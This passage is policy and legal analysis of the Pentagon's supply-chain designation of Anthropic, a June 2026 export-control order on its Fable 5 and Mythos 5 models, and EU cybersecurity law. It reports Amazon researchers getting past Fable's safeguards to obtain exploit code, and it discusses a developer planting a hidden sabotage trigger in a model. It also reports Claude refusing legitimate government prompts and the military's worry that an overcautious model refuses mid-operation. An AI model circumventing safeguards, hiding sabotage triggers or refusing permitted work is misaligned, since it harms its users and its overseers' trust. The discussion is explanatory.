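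On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas started from the principle that judges owe the department "more deference" on questions that involve assessing national security, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Lin had also accepted that she owed deference but found nothing in the record to defer to.

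Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar bad actors in mind, so § 4713 should apply only to suppliers with ill intent. The majority considered the statute's verbs one at a time and concluded that some require no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can mean to decline to allow it. On this reading, a supplier that restricts what a customer may do with a product does both.

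The wording of § 4713 gives this reading some support. It refers to any person, not an adversary, and applies the word "maliciously" only to the introduction of unwanted functions. Congress would not have needed that word if every verb on the list already implied malice.

The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department's stated reasons came largely from Michael's memo, which Lin had found thin, but the majority did not need his theory of remote interference. At the hearing in May, Katsas had suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" and noted the department's remaining concern that the "model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court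 arguments* (2026). Katsas's opinion describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to designate a company that would not permit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On that view, the department was responding to the terms Anthropic insisted on, and defending those terms publicly did not protect the company from designation.

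Anthropic complained that it had no chance to reply before the designation. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it received the § 4713 determination itself on 19 March, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. The majority still let the designation stand. The provision for urgent cases may help the department, since it allows an agency to decide before hearing from the supplier. The department later reconsidered the designation but reaffirmed it in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). A hearing held after a designation is worth less than one held before it, because officials have already committed themselves in public.

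The outcome looks odd beside a case the same court decided five weeks earlier, after the Defense Department put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its list of Chinese military companies. The court held that Hesai should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the listing. Unless the urgency provision explains the difference, a company that the department links to China's armed forces had a stronger right to an early hearing than a company with an American top-secret clearance.

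The two rulings on Anthropic are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the Constitution. An open contract restriction could be "manipulation" by any person under one law without being "subversion" by an adversary under the other. But the same official signed both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so it would be strange if only one was retaliation. Part of the explanation may be that Lin considered the designation together with the President's order and the ban on all commercial activity. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from one department's purchases, which looks more like an ordinary choice of supplier.

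### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about the meaning of § 4713 and, according to CCIA, addressed only that issue. Using the majority's methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that the statute concerns "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

Her reading has some common-sense support. People usually interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. If a sign forbids visitors to "punch, kick or otherwise touch" the exhibits, a visitor who brushes against one has probably not broken the rule. Likewise, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so it probably refers to similar acts. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying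 on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

Henderson's stronger point concerns the consequences of the majority's reading, under which a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Software licences contain many restrictions. A map company may forbid customers to use its maps for guiding vehicles, and a database company may limit the number of users. Either company could be a supply-chain risk if the Secretary found its terms unreasonable. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would do, but this requirement offers little protection if a bare statement is enough to meet it.

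Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the constitutional questions. No appeals judge has yet endorsed Lin's finding of retaliation.

### An open restriction and a hidden one

Drones are a simpler example than AI models. Suppose the Army is considering drones from four makers, none of which wants its drones flown over American cities.

| What the maker does | Does the Army know in advance? | Can a drone stop in mid-flight? |
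|---|---|---|
| Forbids such flights in the contract | Yes | No |
| Builds in an advertised limit that grounds the drone over a city | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a remote switch and says it will enforce the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Hides a shut-off code in the software | No | Yes |

The third maker is dangerous even if its motives are good. The inverter company Deye was such a supplier when it switched off equipment abroad during a commercial dispute, which was a problem whether or not Deye was spying. The D.C. Circuit majority is therefore right that a supplier's motive should not be decisive, because a law that covered only malicious suppliers would miss others that are also dangerous.

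The first maker, however, poses a quite different kind of danger. If the Army breaks the contract, the drone keeps flying and the maker goes to court. The Army can plan around such a supplier because it has read the terms. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic was in this position, since it had written terms restricting the use of its product but no switch to disable it.

The majority seems to have been more worried about the second. A model trained to be cautious may refuse a legitimate request, and nobody can predict every request it will refuse. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal could be disastrous for a crew trying to shoot down a missile.

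But this risk comes from the model's training, so deleting two clauses from a contract would not remove it. Other companies' models can refuse requests too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government can deal with the risk by testing each model on the tasks it will perform and keeping it out of tasks where a single refusal could kill people.

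The fourth possibility, which became the government's main argument, is that a company with strong views on autonomous weapons might secretly train its next model to fail when someone uses it for them. Lin answered that the department tests every new version and had given no evidence that its tests were inadequate. She was probably too confident about the tests, which can miss a hidden trigger in Claude as easily as in a Chinese model.

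Any developer could plant a trigger, so the department needed a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. The company's public refusal was poor evidence of a plan to sabotage the military's AI. A saboteur needs access, so it would have signed the contract and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic put its access at risk by objecting openly. A company can be open about one thing and deceitful about another, but the department had found no sign of deceit in two years of working with Anthropic.

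The case also complicates the preference for rules based on conduct, which are fairer than rules based on identity only when the conduct is actually dangerous. The department acted because of what Anthropic had done, not because of anyone's nationality, and if Lin is right, that included criticising the government.

### Relying on a supplier in wartime

The Pentagon has a serious complaint even without the theory of sabotage. Suppose the Navy spends two years building its planning software around Claude, and Anthropic then releases a better model with a third restriction on its use, perhaps on choosing targets for cyberattacks. The Navy can keep the old model, which will soon be out of date, accept the new terms, or spend months moving to another supplier in the middle of a war. Axios reported that the department's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect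 of new red lines".

Exceptions are a problem too. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, no commander would want an operation to depend on reaching a company by phone. Ukraine had a similar experience in 2022, when Elon Musk declined its request to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The attack could not go ahead as planned, even though Musk had not sabotaged anything.

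The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere, which would have freed the military from Anthropic's terms without calling the company a threat to the country. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

The government answered that ending its own contract would not be enough, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell. If a company supplies the Air Force with maintenance software that runs on Claude, the Air Force has no contract with Anthropic to cancel. This is the best reason for doing more than ending the contract. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and a milder remedy was available. The department could have added a clause to each new contract barring components that come with limits on lawful military use. The clause would apply equally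 to every supplier, and Hegseth had already ordered a similar one for AI contracts in January.

Just Security pointed out that the six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with the theory of sabotage, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to keep a suspected saboteur's software in military systems for that long. The phase-out fits better with the argument about dependence, because replacing software that people rely on takes time. The Pentagon's problem was its dependence on Anthropic, and the normal remedy for that is a second supplier. But the laws Hegseth used are for removing dangerous products, so he had to describe Anthropic as dangerous to use them.

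Secretaries of defence must be able to refuse terms that they think could endanger lives, and judges are poorly qualified to say which terms those are. That is a good reason for courts to let the department choose its suppliers, but a much weaker reason to let it attach a label that drives away a company's other customers.

### What happened to contractors

Many contractors acted before they knew what the orders meant. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which neither designation covered. Trade associations told Lin about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members without clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude.

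A software company may have used Claude to write a tenth of the code in a product it sells to the Navy, even if the finished product does not contain or call Claude. The company has to decide whether this counts as "using" Claude for defence work, and it could lose the contract if it decides wrongly. The cautious choice is to stop using Claude everywhere, so a ban can have much of the effect of Hegseth's boycott even after a court has struck the boycott down.

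Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then.

The effect on speech is harder to measure. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. Their brief suggests that the designation had not silenced everyone, but they wrote as individuals, who have less to lose than a company with a large Pentagon contract.

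After the two rulings, contractors may deal with Anthropic in their civilian business but may not use Claude in their work for the Defense Department. Lin's ruling also bars most civilian agencies from carrying out the President's order, though they can still stop using Claude for ordinary reasons. Neither ruling concerned the separate export-control order that the Commerce Department had used in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

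On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and reply that Congress required. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under § 4713 remains in force.

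## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic kept Claude out of defence work but left everyone else free to use it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for almost everyone, including Americans, for eighteen days. It relied on export law, although most customers only exchanged messages with the models over the internet.

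### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

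Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

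Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

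On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in return. Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", but gave no criteria for judging either condition.

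### How a conversation became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. He cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

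The department has not published its full reasoning, but the letter seems to depend on three steps:

1. An AI model is "technology", which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.
2. Letting someone use the model releases that technology to them.
3. If the user is abroad, the release is an export. If the user is a foreign national in the United States, it is a deemed export.

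If all three hold, a Canadian engineer needs a licence to use Fable 5 in Toronto, and still needs one after moving to Boston on a work visa.

The second step is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter departs from the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud services, and that Congress would not need the pending Remote Access Security Act if the bureau already had this power.

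The department's best answer is that access to a model makes distillation possible. But in a close parallel, the bureau's rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it is a better argument for policing suspicious accounts than for cutting off people who ask only a few.

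Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. That could justify requiring a licence for some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. A Chinese agency could use a front company in Canada, which is some reason to look beyond Chinese customers. But it could also use one in Delaware, and the letter would not have required a licence for that company unless Anthropic knew who was behind it.

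Controlling a chip is simpler in most respects.

| | A chip | A model's unpublished weights | A model offered online |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign customer gets | The chip | A working copy | Answers |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Rarely | No | Yes, within minutes |
| What the supplier usually knows | The buyer and delivery address | The recipient | An account and a payment method |
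| Whether sending it abroad is an export | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

The government has to check a chip's buyer before shipment because it probably won't get another chance. Anthropic can cut off a Fable customer at any time, so it can wait for signs of misuse, although it cannot take back an answer that has already helped a hacker. A licence requirement for chips going to China doesn't affect American buyers, but the June letter did, because the same website served everyone.

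### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive Chinese intelligence of any capability that Amazon's researchers had found, because it could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

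Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A congresswoman asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, which the Commerce Department has not published.

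Officials had reason to worry on 12 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a broad bypass of Fable's safeguards could have given the public Mythos-level hacking abilities, and nobody could be sure that evening how broadly Amazon's method worked. That would justify an urgent call to Anthropic and perhaps a short suspension of Fable 5. But it is a poor reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who did not need a bypass to use its abilities.

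Nationality was also a poor test of who might misuse the bypass. An American criminal could have used it, and most of the foreigners who lost access had no interest in hacking. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, whoever tries it. However, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

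### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to handle such risks by agreement. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
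2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Before finishing the framework, the government asked OpenAI to restrict a release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the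 green light" for a broad release.

Officials finished the framework around the end of July but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

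The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal communications. It has a good reason to withhold the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, because a developer could train a model to score just below it. But it could still publish the deadlines, the grounds for delaying a release and the way to challenge a decision.

### Whether this is licensing

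Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), he asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

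Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created such a system. But the government punished one developer, a second then agreed to delay its launch, and officials later cleared that launch, so every other developer now knows what might happen if it refuses. Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour a company he had invested in, or to give his own party early access to a model before an election.

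Some of the criticism comes from outside the administration's usual opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, also describes an involuntary preapproval system.

The administration denies this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases. The same report cites two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. Kessler's testimony also makes the denial harder to accept. Asked what would happen if a developer did not volunteer, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

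The June letter imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it complied with a request and nobody has shown that officials threatened it. But the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model, which probably made it harder to refuse. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the summer of 2026, though it is too early to say how the framework works in practice while its terms are secret.

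An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because they would know the criteria and could appeal. Under the present system, cooperating with the government may not protect them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

### What customers lost

There is no good public estimate of the cost to customers. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could move to an older Claude model the same evening. Customers who needed the strongest model had no equivalent, and their contracts may not have helped. Spencer Fane notes that suppliers typically give credits for short outages and let customers cancel after very long ones, but an eighteen-day shutdown by government order falls between the two.

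Customers abroad fared worse. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access weakened some allies' cyber defences. American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A foreign bank or hospital might therefore have spent weeks without a tool that its American counterpart was already using to fix the same software.

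The episode also gives foreign companies a reason to prefer models that the US government cannot cut off. A Chinese model that a company has already downloaded keeps working regardless of any US order to its developer. If enough foreign customers choose Chinese models for this reason, the controls will have helped Chinese developers, even though they were meant to hold back the Chinese government.

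### Speed, secrecy and review

An emergency power over AI models is easy to justify. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards that lets anyone attack power grids, officials cannot spend two months collecting public comments, and announcing the details would help attackers. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

But the need for speed does not explain why officials withheld the details from Anthropic, the company best placed to fix the problem, or why there were no outside checks. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had first invited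 Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 export-control law requires for emerging technologies.

Under a better procedure, the department could still suspend a model at once, but the order would lapse after a week unless officials had shown the company their evidence and told it what would end the suspension. They could show any classified evidence to a judge in private and publish an unclassified explanation once the company had fixed the flaw. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

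Published criteria need not reveal much to attackers. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. The government should do its own scoring, since a developer has an incentive to rate its own flaws as minor.

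Court review is the hardest part to obtain under current law. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for short-lived measures that the government is likely to repeat against the same party. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which may help Legion argue for that exception.

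## European security duties for software makers and cloud providers

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models restricted people because of their nationality. The European Union's main security laws for technology companies apply mostly according to what a company supplies, so a Chinese camera maker and a German one must meet the same standard. One of these laws covers software and connected devices, and another covers the cloud providers that banks rely on. In January 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a third law that would exclude suppliers based on their home country. By the end of November, national governments had reportedly dropped its most controversial part.

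### A volunteer's library in a security camera

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Makers must design their products securely and keep fixing flaws after the sale. Most of the duties begin on 11 December 2027, and national authorities can then fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

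Suppose a volunteer called Marta maintains a free library that decodes video. A foundation supports the project and runs the servers she uses to build new releases. A company in Stuttgart downloads the library from a public package site and includes it in a security camera.

| | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Someone who sends Marta a patch | None |
| Marta | None, unless she makes a business of the library |
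| The package site | None for hosting alone |
| The foundation | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, report some attacks |
| The camera company | Check the library before using it, fix flaws anywhere in the camera, tell Marta about flaws in her code, report attacks |

Marta can publish regular releases, accept donations and take money from the camera company without becoming a "manufacturer" under the law. She would become one if she sold an edition of the software or charged more for technical support than it cost her. This distinction is sensible, but it could discourage a maintainer who wants to earn a few thousand euros a year and cannot afford a lawyer.

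The foundation is an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. Its duties are light, and the authorities cannot fine it for neglecting them. In return, it may not give the library the CE mark, which makers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.

The camera company has most of the duties, which seems right, since it chose the library and earns the money. It cannot make Marta repair anything. If it finds a flaw in her code, it must tell her, fix its own cameras and, where appropriate, give her the fix. Marta might still receive questionnaires from fifty such companies, each trying to show that it has checked her library. The law allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, which the companies could pay for, so that one check would serve all of them.

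The first draft, from 2022, protected open-source developers much less. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Cyber Resilience Act* says that several open-source groups complained of a "chilling effect on open source software development". The Python Software Foundation feared that it could be liable for free code in other people's commercial products. Lawmakers then created the steward's role and widened the exemptions, which dealt with the most serious objections. The final law doesn't require contributors to give their names or nationalities, so they can keep their pseudonyms.

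### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One duty has already begun. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report attacks that exploit flaws in their products, including products they sold years ago. If hackers used a flaw in Marta's library to take over cameras, the company would have to do the following:

1. Send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack.
2. Send a fuller notification within 72 hours.
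3. Send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or a workaround.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice.

It is unclear when the foundation must start reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* adds that stewards will use the platform "once applicable", apparently because the article on stewards does not apply until December 2027. But *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, tells "all entities" to report now.

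There is little evidence yet on compliance. The platform was still not live on 29 June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), so companies had little time to practise. Nobody seems to have published the number of reports since September. The number would be hard to interpret anyway, because a low one could mean that attacks were rare or that companies had failed to notice or report them.

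The platform also creates a risk, because it collects details of flaws that hackers are using and that makers may not have fixed. A spy who broke into it would learn a great deal. A national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional cases, and in December 2025 the European Commission set out the conditions for doing so. The risk is smaller than it would be under China's rules, because the European rule covers flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. China gives companies two days to tell the government about flaws in their products, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

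### What a patient attacker could still do

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly addresses carelessness. A camera company, for example, can check a software component by looking for a CE mark, reviewing its update history, searching public databases for known flaws or running extra tests. In early 2024, XZ Utils would have done well on update history and known flaws, largely because of work by Jia Tan, who was also planting a backdoor in it. A company that installed new releases promptly would have received the backdoor sooner than one that waited.

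Extra tests might have caught the xz backdoor, but the law does not specify which tests to run. Its examples do not include comparing a release with the project's public code, the check most likely to have exposed Tan's altered files. The Commission could add this check to the voluntary attestations. One such check of xz would have protected every company that used it. The reporting duty would not have helped, because a company cannot report an attack that nobody has noticed.

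Makers must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The list need only cover top-level components, but an attacker may target one several layers down, as happened when xz was used to compromise a login program. Authorities can collect these lists and jointly assess which packages Europe depends on most. They would still have to find out how many people can publish each package, since the lists do not include that.

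A Chinese inverter company could meet every technical requirement, put the CE mark on its products and still have a remote connection that Beijing could order it to misuse. The law leaves national governments free to restrict suppliers because of "non-technical" factors such as pressure from a supplier's own government. In 2024, for example, Lithuania's parliament barred companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. The rule is based on the supplier's identity, but it is narrower than a ban on Chinese equipment because the owner can keep the inverter and disconnect it from the manufacturer.

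### The plan to list high-risk suppliers

The EU first tried to deal with Huawei through recommendations. In 2020 it urged governments to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of their 5G networks, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 had imposed restrictions. The European Commission (2026), in *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, proposed binding rules for 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and telecommunications. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* describes this as the first time the EU has used a mandatory instrument for such trade restrictions. Under the original proposal, the process would go roughly as follows:

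1. National authorities assess the risks in a supply chain within six months.
2. The Commission designates a country as "posing cybersecurity concerns".
3. It identifies the key assets in a sector, meaning the equipment or software whose failure or compromise would do the most damage.
4. It lists suppliers that are based in the designated country, or that the country's government, companies or citizens control.
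5. Operators remove those suppliers' components from key assets. Mobile networks get at most 36 months, and a company that keeps the components risks a fine of up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

In deciding whether to designate a country, the Commission would consider whether it makes companies report flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether independent courts can correct abuses, and whether hackers operate from its territory without the government helping to stop them. China fits these criteria closely, though they do not name it.

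Suppliers, however, would be listed because of who owns them. A software company in Berlin would qualify if its controlling owner were a Chinese citizen who had lived in the city for twenty years. The Commission would let the company respond before listing it, but only on where it is based and who controls it. To argue that its product is safe, the company would have to apply for an exemption, pay a fee and provide "clear evidence" that its measures rule out interference by the Chinese government. Even an honest company would find this very hard to prove if it had engineers in Shenzhen. The decision could take nine months.

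The same proposal contains better tools, which do not depend on who owns the supplier. The Commission could require operators in critical sectors to cut off remote access, isolate parts of their networks from each other, have outsiders test their equipment, or buy from more than one supplier.

### What removal would cost

The Commission estimates that removing high-risk equipment would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over five years. If the cost stayed the same each year, the total would be €17 billion to €21.5 billion. The Commission also expects simpler rules to save businesses up to €15.3 billion over the same period. But those savings would be spread across many other companies, and the EU could simplify its rules without requiring operators to remove equipment.

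Other estimates come from groups with a financial stake. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) reports a study by SEO Amsterdam Economics that put Dutch companies' first-year losses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion. The Netherlands China Business Council commissioned the study, and the top of the range is more than seven times the bottom, so it mainly shows how much the losses depend on which products the Commission would ban. The heads of 17 European telecommunications operators warned that removing equipment could use up money they need for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). They are right that money spent on removal cannot also fund new networks, though some of them chose the cheaper equipment after years of warnings.

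The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE makes a more useful objection in its position paper *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026), which calls for clear criteria and thresholds, consultation with affected companies, and restrictions only where existing rules cannot deal with the risk. The Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, similarly told parliament in June that the criteria and procedures for designating whole countries and suppliers were not clear or detailed enough.

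China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected in April that the idea of non-technical risk was "highly subjective and arbitrary", that the proposal could break world trade rules, and that national security was a matter for member states. It threatened countermeasures if the EU went ahead. Whether a country's laws force companies to hand over unfixed flaws can be checked fairly objectively, which weakens the complaint about subjectivity. The complaint is stronger against treating every company controlled by that country's citizens as guilty because of those laws.

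### Why governments dropped the list of countries

EU governments have reportedly abandoned the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that regulators would instead focus on individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) points out that Huawei therefore remains exposed. Governments have also asked for a more flexible deadline than 36 months, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. None of this is law yet, because the governments must still agree on a text with the European Parliament. Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis thinks that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

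The change would probably make the law fairer, provided that officials have to explain what is wrong with each supplier and let it answer. The Berlin company could then show that its owner's nationality did not affect its software. But a list of companies can soon be out of date, like the American order against DeepSeek.

Groothuis also has a point about influence. If the reports are right that governments gave up the power because China threatened them, rather than because they thought it unfair, Beijing now has a reason to make the same threat when the EU proposes to ban a particular company.

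### Cloud providers that banks cannot do without

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including cloud providers. Three European supervisory authorities use the registers to work out which providers the financial system could not easily do without.

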